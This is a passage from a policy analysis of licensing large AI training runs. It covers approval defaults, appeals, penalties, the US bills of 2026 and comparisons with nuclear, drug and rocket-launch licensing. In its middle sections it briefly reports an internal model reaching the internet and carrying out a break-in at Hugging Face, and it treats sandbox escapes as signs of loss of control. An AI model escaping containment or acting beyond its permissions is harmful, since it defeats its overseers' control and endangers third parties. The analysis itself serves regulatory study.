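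3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ ≈ 0.10

If the developer can send the same application to a new panel each time, its chance of winning within three attempts is 1 − 0.896³, or about 28%. Requiring all three judges to approve would cut that to about 2%, but would also turn down 27% of first applications that nine-tenths of the judges support. Sending a repeat application back to the same panel and making the developer explain what has changed would have fewer drawbacks.

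### When the deadline passes

A law that puts the burden of persuasion on developers can lose most of its effect if applications are approved automatically when the agency misses its deadline. Suppose the agency receives 40 applications a year but has enough staff to review only 24, so the other 16 runs start without a review. In the earlier example of a run whose risk was either 0.0001 or 0.01, the safer run gained society about $9 billion on average and the more dangerous one lost about $90 billion. If two of the 16 unreviewed runs are the dangerous kind, then on average the 14 safer ones gain about $126 billion and the two dangerous ones lose about $180 billion.

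Even this comparison overstates the case for permission by default, because it assumes that the safe runs would otherwise be lost, when usually they would only start late. A 60-day delay would cost the hypothetical developer $288 million if its chips stood idle. At an interest rate of 5% a year, postponing a $9 billion benefit by 60 days would cost about $74 million more, for a total of roughly $360 million. If a dangerous run costs $90 billion, permission by default makes sense only when fewer than about one in 250 unreviewed applications is dangerous.

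Refusal by default has a different weakness, which is that a backlog holds up training runs. An agency that falls 16 applications further behind each year will have 48 waiting after three years, which is two years' work. Congress could then stop large training runs by cutting the agency's budget, without voting for a ban.

CAIP's bill leans towards refusal. Its drafters foresaw that the agency might lack the capacity to meet the 60-day target for decisions. Because training without a permit would be a crime, a developer would normally have to wait for a late decision. Jules Robins, a reader of Mowshowitz's, liked that the bill's structure favours not issuing a permit when officials disagree.

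If the panel misses its deadline, one compromise would be to let the developer train up to the size of its largest previously licensed run, under the same safeguards. Forecasts are most reliable in that range. If the hypothetical developer already had a licence for a run of 10^26 FLOP, it could train for 39 days while the panel finished its work, but would then have to stop if the panel still had not decided.

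### Appeals, suspension and revocation

Under CAIP's bill, a company refused a license could appeal to a permanent board, which could consider the question afresh, and then to the courts. Mowshowitz thinks this is backwards, because it gives companies extra chances in the way criminal procedure does to protect innocent defendants, even though wrongly approving a dangerous training run is worse than wrongly refusing a safe one. Robins says the bill partly remedies the problem by giving a second agency official legal standing to challenge a head who is not cautious enough.

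The law also has to specify whether a refusal or suspension stays in force during an appeal. A developer allowed to train while appealing a refusal might finish its 117-day run before a court heard the case. Suspensions raise the same problem. OpenAI could have been ordered to stop when an agent first reached the internet, 45 days before the Hugging Face break-in began. If a 60-day appeal had put that order on hold, the break-in would have ended before the appeal did.

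Suspensions should therefore take effect immediately. Since each day of suspension would cost the hypothetical developer $4.8 million, it should get a hearing within days before someone who did not issue the order. The developer must also be technically able to obey the order. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful models, according to Scripps News.

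Revoking a training licence permanently stops the run, but it has little effect once training is complete and the company holds the weights. CAIP's bill addresses this by requiring a separate permit to possess weights. It would also let the President declare an AI emergency for up to a year, extendable only by an act of Congress. During the emergency, the government could suspend permits, seize weights, restrict access to hardware or halt frontier development.

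Mowshowitz dislikes emergency powers, but argues that a president facing a dangerous AI system would act even without them, and that acting under some other name would be worse. Events in June 2026, two years after he wrote this, are a good example.

### Fines and prison

A fine deters a company only if

probability of detection × fine > gain from breaking the rule

Suppose the invented developer could avoid a two-week stop, costing about $67 million, by ignoring a hold point. If it has an even chance of getting caught, the fine must exceed $134 million to deter it. A June 2026 draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act set a civil penalty of $1 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. A developer could treat that as a small fee for ignoring the rule. The EU's maximum fine for large providers is 3% of global turnover,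 or $600 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue. A fine of that size would deter this violation as long as the chance of detection was above about 11%.

Larger fines deter companies only up to a point, because a company cannot pay more than it owns, and one that expects to win the whole market may accept the risk. Prison sentences punish the people who make the decision. CAIP's bill would impose 10 to 25 years in prison for defying an emergency order, training after a refusal, knowingly breaking a permit's conditions, or knowingly lying in an application. Prosecutors would have to prove intent or knowledge, so an engineer who made an honest mistake would face little risk of prison.

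The bill's lesser offences carry sentences of six months to a year. They include using or improving a frontier model without a permit, submitting a knowingly misleading application, and deliberately lowering a model's test score to avoid scrutiny. Mowshowitz thinks rigging a test score deserves the heavier penalty, because it amounts to lying to the regulator. He also notes that training without ever applying is a lesser offence, while training after a refusal is a major one. A developer that expects a refusal would therefore risk less by not applying. The simplest correction is to punish developers who knowingly evade the permit system at least as severely as those who defy a refusal.

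### The federal bills of 2026

Members of Congress proposed four main bills or drafts on frontier AI in 2026. None had become law by 4 December, and any not passed before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse. Democrats will control the next Congress, so the texts matter mostly as starting points for new bills.

The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would go furthest. Senator Sanders introduced the Senate version on 23 September and Representative Casar introduced the House version a day later, and each went to a committee. Besides imposing the ban and pause described earlier, the act would let a new Department of Artificial Intelligence annually adjust the threshold of 10^25 operations, according to The Standard.

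Press reports differ on whether the bill would license training, but their accounts are compatible because they cover separate requirements. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a process that would give AI laboratories credentials to work on advanced systems, which concerns the company's federal charter. The Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times mentions only federal approval of finished models before deployment. Tom's Guide reports both requirements.

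The bill would make permission to train depend on a company having a charter, much as the 2023 Blumenthal–Hawley framework would have licensed companies. None of these accounts mentions a separate application for each run, like the one in *Certified Safe*. The department might still add one, since the summary by Sanders and Casar says the department would set up "model review processes" for safe development as well as deployment.

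The department would evaluate models with advice from a board of experts, and companies would have to give the department access to their systems, staff and facilities. It could order a company to modify a dangerous system, disconnect it from the internet or disable it. Company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals who recklessly broke certain rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could be banned from the industry for ten years. A company could lose its charter and forfeit its technology, which the government could then destroy.

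The definition of the banned technology has to be clear because recklessness is easier to prove than the knowledge that CAIP's bill requires for most of its serious offences. The sponsors' one-page summary covers AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across "a broad range" of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. When they introduced the bill, they described the technology as AI that exceeds human abilities across most domains, according to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Both versions also cover AI capable of disempowering humanity. The later wording gives developers more room, but someone facing 20 years in prison would still need to know how many domains count as "most" and who measures them.

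Senator Adam Schiff's *MONITOR Act* would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Private auditors called independent verification organisations would do the testing. According to Hashim and colleagues, the Act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's practice of clearing releases. Like any release licence, it would not cover purely internal models, such as the one behind the Hugging Face break-in.

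The *SAFE AI Act* is a discussion draft from Democratic representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican representative Celeste Maloy. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block the release of any model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties, so victims of a break-in by a model would have a clearer claim for compensation.

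The SAFE draft could affect training without licensing it. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require developers to set and follow limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the inputs to frontier model development, which could presumably include computation. CAISI could also require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would allow it to ban fully automated AI research. These general rules would not by themselves make a company wait for approval before every run.

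Most of the SAFE draft's measures would start 18 months after enactment, though the Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost at once. If the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year, they will be about 11 times larger by the end of that period.

The *FRONTIER Act* has changed since the version whose size limits and deadlines appear above. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the original on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Its stated purpose was federal oversight of both development and deployment, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act*. As *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* explains, the original relied on licensed private auditors and let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a developer's training by emergency order.

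The July version would have given the government more information than power to act. *Congress moves at tech pace* lists a public register of large developers, disclosure of who owns them, and a duty to report critical incidents within 72 hours, down from 15 days in an earlier draft. Developers would have had to report three of the four kinds of incident even if no harm had occurred. But the paper also concludes that the government could still have acted only on large events. Officials might therefore have received a report that agents had reached the internet, weeks before a break-in, and still had no grounds to stop the run.

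Representative Lori Trahan's revised version still relies on private auditors and lets the government block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three Commerce Department plans, with no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte is not a formal sponsor.

The four plans would place the burden of proof differently. The clearest way to see this is to ask what happens if officials do nothing:

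| Plan | What it mainly controls | Who evaluates | Result if officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Companies that train advanced models, and each release | A new federal department | The pause continues. After it ends, unapproved models stay unreleased |
| MONITOR Act | Release | Private auditors | The model stays unreleased |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Internal use and release, with possible limits on training | Government staff inside companies | An untested model should stay unused. A tested one that meets the standards can go ahead |
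| Revised FRONTIER Act | Models the government considers dangerous | Private auditors | The model goes ahead |

A shortage of staff would therefore have opposite effects under the Sanders–Casar bill and the FRONTIER Act. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, the pause would last until the department was fully staffed, so the Senate could prolong it indefinitely by refusing to confirm the department's leaders, as could Congress by refusing to fund it. Under the FRONTIER Act, a weak office would leave developers mostly free to continue. The MONITOR Act puts the burden of proof on developers most directly, but only after they have trained the model.

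### Controlling releases without a licensing law

The government began to control releases in June 2026 without any of these bills. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that asked for a voluntary framework for frontier models. It specified that nothing in the relevant section authorised mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that kept Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models out of public use until 1 July.

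On 26 June OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but offered it only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI had shown officials its plans and the models' abilities beforehand, and said it limited the preview at their request. Altman called this "bad news" because OpenAI had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad release.

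*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these steps add up to a licensing system without explicit authority from Congress. OpenAI had good reason to treat a request as an order, because the government had just taken a competitor's products off the market. The Center says that experts across the political spectrum describe the system the same way.

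The Commerce Department usually controls exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows it to require licences for sending sensitive technology abroad or giving foreigners access to it. A service that anyone can use online is hard to limit to Americans, which may explain why an export restriction removed the models for everybody. The clause in the June order means only that the order itself creates no licensing power, so the department keeps the powers it already has under other laws. The export controls contradicted the administration's stated policy, but that alone does not make them unlawful. In the OpenAI case, there was no public order for a court to review.

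In practice, both companies carried the burden of persuasion, since their models stayed restricted until the government was satisfied. They had no published standard to meet, and officials had no deadline for deciding. The voluntary framework that followed in August was also secret.

The Center for American Progress accepts that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but its main concern is abuse. The Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February over its attempt to label the company a supply chain risk, so outsiders could not tell whether the export controls were a response to danger or a punishment. The think tank also imagines a president giving one party's campaign early access to a model, or delaying a model while a competitor he has invested in releases its own. It offers no evidence that either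 has happened, but such abuse would be hard to discover under a secret system.

It wants Congress to authorise temporary restrictions, with mandatory public disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. That would keep the speed that made the June action useful. Access to Anthropic's models returned after 19 days, and GPT-5.6 went from preview to reported clearance in 12, both well under CAIP's 60 days. But outsiders don't know what officials tested, so they can't tell whether the officials were efficient or checked little.

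The administration has continued to add requirements. Hashim and colleagues report that the SI Force, a White House body, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

### Whether CAISI could judge applications

CAISI is the obvious candidate to review applications for a training licence. But the voluntary testing agreements that the Commerce Department announced in May cover finished models. CAISI would need a developer's past forecasts, records from its data centres, details of its sandboxes and interviews with its staff to judge a training run. A company could decline to provide these unless a law required it.

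The number of people CAISI would need depends mostly on the compute threshold. Suppose ten specialists spend 40 working days reviewing an application, two more people monitor the run full-time for 80 working days, and two hold points take 25 person-days each. That comes to 610 person-days per run, or almost three people working for a year. If five developers each did two large runs a year, CAISI would need about 28 reviewers. A lower threshold that covered 80 runs a year would require more than 220.

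In 2024, Congress set aside up to $10 million for CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute. At $250,000 per person, that would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. CAISI's budget may well be larger now, but reviewing ten runs a year seems affordable even on the 2024 budget. Fees could pay for a much bigger staff, since $10 million is less than 2% of the cost of the hypothetical developer's run.

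Hiring the right people is harder. CAIP's bill would let its agency hire faster than usual and pay up to 150% of the normal base rate for many posts, though leading AI companies can pay much more. The bill would also bar anyone who had worked at a frontier lab in the past three years from senior positions. This protects against conflicts of interest, but someone eligible in December 2026 would have left their lab by December 2023, before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. Mowshowitz also worries that the rule may be too strict. A shorter wait, combined with bans on owning AI shares and ruling on a former employer's applications, would bring in people with more recent experience.

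Private auditors could add capacity, which is one reason the MONITOR and FRONTIER bills rely on them. The auditors would still need supervision. According to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, the office in the July version would have had to license the auditors, write rules for their reports, read developers' confidential risk and incident reports, revise the size thresholds, collect fees, and advise the Secretary on emergency orders. That version also required Congress's audit office to report every year on whether the auditors were still independent of the companies they examined. Auditors may also be scarce, since several developers have to hire them by the end of December and a licensing agency would want the same specialists.

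CAISI's legal basis is also weak. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick created it in its present form, so a later secretary could reorganise or close it without Congress's approval. The June draft would have written it into law. Someone with experience of government told Mowshowitz that an existing agency would handle licensing better than the new one CAIP proposed, because it would already have managers and enforcement staff. Mowshowitz thought this plausible, but saw advantages in a new agency that could move quickly and attract better people.

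Building on CAISI would probably be faster than creating the new department that Sanders and Casar propose. CAISI could review a handful of very large runs if Congress made it permanent and gave it perhaps 30 to 50 dedicated specialists and the right to inspect developers' records. Without that right, extra staff would mostly check what the companies chose to show them.

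## How licensing of nuclear plants, medicines and rocket launches has worked

Three American agencies have long done the kind of work CAISI might take on. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses power reactors, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses rocket launches. In each system, a company must satisfy officials before it goes ahead, but the required evidence and the results differ greatly.

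### Building and operating a reactor

Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's older procedure, Part 50, a company needs a construction permit to build a reactor and an operating licence to run it. Part 52 combines the permit and the licence, so the company settles most safety questions before construction starts. Both procedures suit large water-cooled reactors best, according to Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026).

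The two-step procedure resembles a training licence followed by a release licence. An early dispute concerned how much a company must prove at the first step. In 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company applied to build an experimental reactor about 35 miles from Detroit. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, granted a provisional construction permit, although its safety advisers were noncommittal at best. Three labour unions argued that the commission had to be as sure of the reactor's safety before construction as before operation.

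The US Supreme Court disagreed in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961). To permit construction, the commission needed only reasonable assurance that a reactor of that general type could run at that site without undue risk. It could leave the definitive safety finding until the company applied to operate the reactor. Justice William O. Douglas dissented, arguing that once a company had spent millions, the momentum would be on its side. The reactor started up in 1963. Three years later, a loose piece of metal blocked the coolant and some of the fuel melted, though nobody was hurt.

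The definitive finding on a reactor can wait until the operating licence because a reactor without fuel cannot melt down. An AI model gains its dangerous abilities during training, the stage that corresponds to construction. A regulator that required only reasonable assurance before training and left the hard questions until release would ask them too late. Hold points correspond better to the operating licence, since each one comes before the next increase in danger.

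The applicant normally bears the burden of proof in Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) hearings, under the NRC's *§ 2.325 Burden of proof*. A rule for hearings on storing spent fuel, the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 2.1117 Burden of proof* (2010), more explicitly gives the applicant the "risk of non-persuasion". Under that rule, anyone who wants a full hearing, including an opponent, must show that one is needed.

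In January 2022 the NRC refused an application from Oklo, a start-up that wanted to build a small reactor in Idaho. Oklo had not supplied enough information about possible accidents and safety systems, so the NRC could refuse without showing that the reactor was dangerous.

### Adequate protection

The Atomic Energy Act requires "adequate protection" of public health and safety but does not define it numerically. Under a 1985 rule, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could order most safety changes at plants it had already licensed only if the benefit justified the cost. A federal appeals court struck down the rule in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987) because the rule let the NRC consider cost when deciding what adequate protection required.

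The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must require whatever measures are needed for adequate protection, regardless of cost. This standard allows some risk, so a plant that meets it can still be made safer. The NRC may weigh costs against benefits when deciding whether to require further improvements.

A training licence could work the same way. Developers would have to contain the model and protect its weights regardless of cost, while the regulator could weigh the cost of extra monitoring against its benefit. This differs from the decision rule described earlier, under which a large enough benefit can justify almost any risk.

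### Why reactors became so expensive

Few American reactors have opened in recent decades. President Trump's order *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025) counts 133 completed reactors that the government authorised between 1954 and 1978, but only two authorised since then that have entered commercial operation. MIT Climate Portal (2026) counts three reactors built since 2000 because it includes one that received its construction permit in the 1970s. Companies cancelled plans for more than 30 others.

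The two newer reactors are at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Licensing took about four years, from 2008 to 2012, and the second reactor entered service in 2024. The project cost more than $30 billion, compared with an original estimate of $14 billion. NuScale, which designs small reactors, said it spent more than $500 million preparing its first application for design approval. That figure includes engineering work it would have needed anyway. The NRC's technical review of the application took about three and a half years.

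Licensing only partly explains the high cost of nuclear plants. *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) found that 72% of the rise in plant costs between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect expenses such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings. New safety rules increased some of these expenses, but poor management also raised costs. In a survey of workers at six plants, missing materials and tools accounted for 27% of unproductive time.

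Eash-Gates and colleagues also studied containment buildings, the steel and concrete shells that keep radioactive material inside during an accident. Their direct cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. About 30% of the increase came from safety inspectors and other safety staff interrupting work on site. The rest came mainly from redesign and falling productivity, which safety rules also affected in ways that are hard to measure. The 30% figure may therefore understate the effect of regulation, and it covers only one part of a plant.

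Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns*, compared models of a well-run plant and a typical plant, both completed in 1987. The typical plant cost $1.31 billion more, including interest, and took 26 months longer:

| Responsible party | Share of extra cost | Share of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Designers and managers | 40.6% | 27.8% |
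| Construction subcontractors | 26.1% | 19.1% |
| Regulator | 22.2% | 13.0% |
| Equipment suppliers | 11.2% | 40.1% |

By this estimate, the regulator added about $290 million and three and a half months. Much of that rests on the assumption that the regulator caused the rework that resulted from unfinished designs. Forsyth and colleagues treated licensing fees as negligible. More importantly, both plants had to meet safety rules, so comparing them leaves out whatever those rules cost a well-run plant.

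That omission could be large. The Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* argues that the real cost of regulation comes from the reactor's design, not the paperwork. Its example is the EPR, a French design with two containment structures and four independent backup cooling systems. The EPR needs about twice as much steel and cement per unit of power as other commercial reactors. The institute campaigns for nuclear power, but its distinction between equipment and paperwork is sound.

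Changing the rules during construction can be even more expensive. Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* cites research on reactors that were under construction during the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Their median cost was 2.8 times that of earlier plants, which Pielke attributes to physical rework after the NRC demanded changes.

An AI regulator could avoid most of this problem by fixing the rules when it licenses a run. A run of 117 days is short enough that most improvements to the rules could wait until the next run. The regulator would still need to intervene immediately if it discovered a serious danger.

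The safety record of American nuclear plants is good by comparison. About half of the reactor core melted at Three Mile Island, but most studies found no detectable effect on the health of people nearby. Building fewer reactors also did harm, because many power companies burned coal instead. The climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution worldwide since 1971. Nobody knows how many more lives the cancelled American plants would have saved, or how many of those plants would have been built if licensing had been easier.

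### The nuclear reforms of 2025 and 2026

Trump's order of 23 May 2025 told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to rewrite its regulations within 18 months. The new rules must give the NRC at most 18 months to decide whether a company may build and operate a new reactor, and the NRC must consider the benefits of nuclear power as well as its risks. The order also calls for strict limits on design changes during construction, and for a review of the assumption that even the smallest dose of radiation does some harm.

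If the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission misses a deadline, a cap limits the hourly fees it can collect from the applicant, but the application is not approved automatically. A similar cap could push an AI regulator to decide on time without letting unreviewed training runs begin. But a regulator that depends on fees might then approve a doubtful application just to avoid losing them, so its basic budget should come from another source.

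The NRC finished Part 53, its main new procedure, in March 2026, after Congress asked for it in 2019. Part 53 suits many kinds of reactor and relies more on analysis of each design's risks. According to the NRC, it also lets developers complete licensing in stages. Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors* reports that Part 53 is optional and took effect on 29 April.

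By May the NRC had renewed one plant's licence in under 12 months and given TerraPower a permit to build an advanced reactor in Wyoming, according to POWER magazine's *How Trump’s EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026). The NRC had finished only five of the 27 rules it planned under the executive order, and its chairman conceded that some would miss the 18-month target.

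In October the NRC also let applicants reuse safety data from reactor projects run by the Energy and Defense Departments. Critics worried that some of the data would be classified and that those departments accept different risks, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. In November the NRC set deadlines for hearings, and it expects even complex cases to finish in about 11 to 13.5 months. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) notes that the deadlines apply only to proceedings announced on or after 3 December, so there are no results yet.

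The agency is trying to work faster while losing experienced people. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that interns and fellows would replace some of the agency's most senior staff. It will take years to learn whether the reforms make reactors cheaper, and longer to learn whether they make accidents more likely.

### How the FDA approves a medicine

American drug law began with weak controls. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company sold a liquid medicine for strep throat after testing its flavour, appearance and smell, but not its toxicity. The medicine contained a chemical used as antifreeze and, according to *Certified Safe*, killed more than 100 people. In 1938 Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but a company could start selling if the FDA did not object within 60 days.

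Until 1962, a drug application was approved automatically if the FDA did not act within 60 days, and this rule nearly let thalidomide onto the American market. Beginning in 1960, an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly found the drug's application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period each time. Meanwhile, doctors abroad discovered that thalidomide caused severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress abolished automatic approval, gave the FDA 180 days to review applications, and required companies to prove that a drug works, using "adequate and well-controlled" studies.

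Before testing a new drug on people, a company now sends the FDA its laboratory and animal results and a plan for the trial. The trial can begin after 30 days unless the FDA stops it. Testing usually has three phases:

- Phase 1 gives the drug to between 20 and 100 people, often healthy volunteers, to look for harmful effects and find a suitable dose.
- Phase 2 tests it on up to several hundred patients, to see whether it seems to work and what side effects it has.
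- Phase 3 tests it on hundreds or thousands of patients, usually against a placebo or an existing treatment.

After the trials, the company applies for permission to sell the drug. If the FDA does nothing, a small trial can begin but the drug cannot be sold, so the default becomes stricter as more people face the risk. A training licence could work similarly, with a short review for the part of a run that stays within the size of earlier models and a strict hold point before the run exceeds that size.

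### The record of drug approval

In a study of drug development from 2011 to 2020, the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry group, found that the FDA eventually approved about 91% of the applications it received. But only about 8% of the drugs that entered Phase 1 trials reached the market, because most failed during testing. The approval rate alone therefore makes the system look far more lenient than it is.

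The FDA aims to review a standard application for a new molecule in about 12 months and an urgent one in about eight. Application fees exceed $4 million, but testing costs far more. Estimates of the cost of developing one successful drug, including spending on failed ones, range from around $1 billion to $2.6 billion.

The duty to prove effectiveness had clear benefits. After 1962 the FDA reviewed about 3,400 products it had already allowed on the market and found that more than 1,000 did not work for their claimed uses. But the economist Sam Peltzman pointed out in 1973 that the number of new drugs had fallen by more than half after the law changed. Critics replied that the decline began before 1962 and that some of the missing drugs would have been useless.

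Approval does not guarantee safety. A side effect that affects one patient in 10,000 has about a 74% chance of not appearing in a Phase 3 trial of 3,000 patients. Of 222 new medicines that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010, 71 later had a significant safety problem or warning, although companies withdrew only three.

Delay also harms patients. Congress introduced user fees in 1992 so the FDA could hire more reviewers and decide sooner. In 2008 Tomas Philipson and other economists estimated that the resulting faster access to drugs had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They estimated that drugs that later proved unsafe had taken at most 56,000 years of life. More reviewers can therefore reduce the harm from delay without weakening the standard of proof.

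### Limiting casualties from rocket launches

The FAA uses a numerical limit to protect the public. The operator must show that a launch would cause no more than 0.0001 expected casualties, meaning deaths or serious injuries, across all members of the public. The risk to any one person must not exceed one in a million. The operator estimates the total by adding up the risk in each place where debris might fall:

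expected casualties = sum of (chance of debris falling there × people per square kilometre × area in which the debris would hurt someone)

Suppose a rocket has a 5% chance of breaking up over a stretch of sea with one person for every 10 square kilometres, and its debris would hurt anyone within an area of 0.01 square kilometres. The expected number of casualties is 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.00005, which is half the limit of 0.0001. Over a town with 1,000 people per square kilometre, the expected number would be 0.5, or 5,000 times the limit. An operator can therefore get a licence for an unreliable rocket by choosing a safe route. Similarly, a good sandbox can make it reasonable to train a model whose behaviour is hard to predict.

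The law gives the FAA 180 days to decide on a complete application. It has licensed around 1,000 launches and re-entries since 1989, with no known deaths or serious injuries among the uninvolved public. In one close call in January 2025, debris from SpaceX's Starship fell on the Turks and Caicos Islands and reportedly damaged a car.

A record of 1,000 rocket launches without a casualty cannot confirm that operators are meeting the limit. By the rule of three, it shows only that the chance of a casualty is probably below 0.003 per launch, which is 30 times the limit. Confidence in the system rests mostly on calculations of how rockets fail and where debris lands, and no comparable calculation exists for AI.

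Copying the rocket-launch limit of 0.0001 expected casualties for AI would make little sense. If an AI disaster would kill a million people, its probability would have to be below one in 10 billion. No developer could show that it met that requirement, which is 100,000 times stricter than the limit Wasil and colleagues suggest for widespread loss of control.

Launch licensing also shows the need for strong enforcement. In December 2020 SpaceX asked for a waiver to exceed the public risk limit in a Starship test. The FAA refused, but SpaceX launched anyway. The rocket exploded on landing without hurting anyone, and the FAA made the company investigate its own decision and delayed its next test. The chips that Aguirre describes could prevent AI developers from going ahead with a training run after a regulator has refused it.

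### Where drug-style approval might fit frontier AI

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) asks whether the FDA's system could work for the most capable AI models. It defines approval regulation as required testing combined with the power to refuse permission based on the results. Companies test more thoroughly when approval depends on the results. A company that expects to bring more products to the regulator also has a reason to behave well.

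Carpenter and Ezell argue that the system suits medicines because officials can identify the product, the company and the experiments. Doctors also know most of the ways a drug can hurt people, and how to measure them. Carpenter and Ezell doubted that these conditions held for frontier AI in 2024. Their two greatest concerns were that officials could not enforce the rules, and that tests of AI lack the large samples and well-defined risks of drug trials.

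Carpenter and Ezell thought approval could still become workable. Large training runs use so much computing power that officials might detect them, and high costs could limit the field to a few companies. Governments could begin with lighter rules, such as registration and incident reports, and learn from them. American drug regulation began this way, with a 1906 law that let the government act only after a product was on sale. They concede that gradual learning is a poor plan if the first serious accident is a catastrophe.

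Some of their conditions have since improved. For example, California and the EU now have incident-reporting laws. Medicines and AI models differ in four ways that deserve a closer look.

A drug trial counts events that matter to patients, such as deaths or heart attacks. Nobody can count AI catastrophes that way, and AI evaluation, which Smith described as being in its infancy, has no agreed endpoint. Drug researchers sometimes use a surrogate endpoint, an early sign such as a shrinking tumour, to predict the result that matters. The sandbox escapes discussed earlier would be surrogates for loss of control.

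But surrogates can be badly wrong. In the 1980s doctors gave encainide and flecainide to heart-attack survivors because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats. A large trial found that 7.7% of patients taking them died within about ten months, compared with 3.0% of those taking a placebo. Researchers discovered the mistake by counting deaths, a check that an AI regulator could not safely make.

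This is the most serious difference, but it does not rule out licensing. Nuclear regulators also assess plants without running trials of meltdowns, by examining how a plant could fail, what would stop each failure, and how well the parts work. Belfield compares approving training runs with nuclear safety cases and rocket launches, which are better comparisons than drug trials. But engineers understand pumps and valves much better than anyone understands a large AI model, so an AI safety case needs wider margins.

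Every tablet of an approved drug contains the same molecule, but developers and customers can fine-tune an AI model or connect it to new software, which may make earlier tests irrelevant. Carpenter and Ezell add that officials then cannot easily combine evidence from different versions. The FDA faces a similar problem with software in medical devices, and since 2022 it has had explicit authority to approve planned changes in advance.

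The problem is much greater for a release licence than for a training licence, which covers one run with stated data, methods and computation, before customers can alter the model.

A failed drug usually goes unused and so threatens nobody, but an unreleased AI model can still do damage, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. Carpenter and Ezell therefore raise the possibility of requiring approval for large training runs and data centres.

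Patients can consent to a drug's risks, but most people whom an AI model might harm have not consented to its risks. Launch licensing distinguishes between people who have accepted the risk and people who haven't. The FAA protects people on the ground, while passengers on a spacecraft sign a form accepting the danger, and Congress has largely barred the agency from regulating their safety until 2028.

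Drug companies are often slow to keep the promises they make in return for approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of medicines approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 31% of their commitments to do further research. Once a drug is on sale, its maker has less reason to hurry. An AI regulator should therefore require important tests before a hold point, while the developer still needs its permission.

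### Seven permit systems compared

The table also covers wetland, chemical and pathogen permits. Its last row describes a training licence that takes the approval of forecasts and safeguards from *Certified Safe* and adds a strict burden of persuasion, an alternatives test and limited hardship relief.

| System | What must be shown | Who must show it | Standard | Do alternatives count? | Does hardship count? |
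|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plant | The plant can operate safely | Applicant | Adequate protection, whatever it costs | Only in the environmental review | As a ground for relief from a particular rule, if there is no undue risk |
| Medicine | The drug works and its benefits outweigh its risks | Manufacturer | Substantial evidence from well-controlled studies | Existing treatments affect the weighing, but the drug need not beat them | Not the company's; seriously ill patients may get early access |
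| Rocket launch | The public faces little danger | Launch operator | At most 0.0001 expected casualties | Only in the environmental review | Not in itself; waivers must not endanger the public |
| Wetland | No practicable alternative does less harm | Applicant | Clear demonstration if the project need not be near water | Yes, and they can decide the case | Cost helps decide what is practicable |
| EU chemical | Adequate control, or benefits above risks and no suitable alternative | Applicant | No more than negligible doubt about alternatives | Yes, unless control is adequate | The applicant's ability to afford a substitute counts |
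| Pathogen research (2017 framework) | The benefits justify the risk | Researchers supply evidence; reviewers make the findings | Expert judgement, with no numerical limit | Yes, if equally effective | No |
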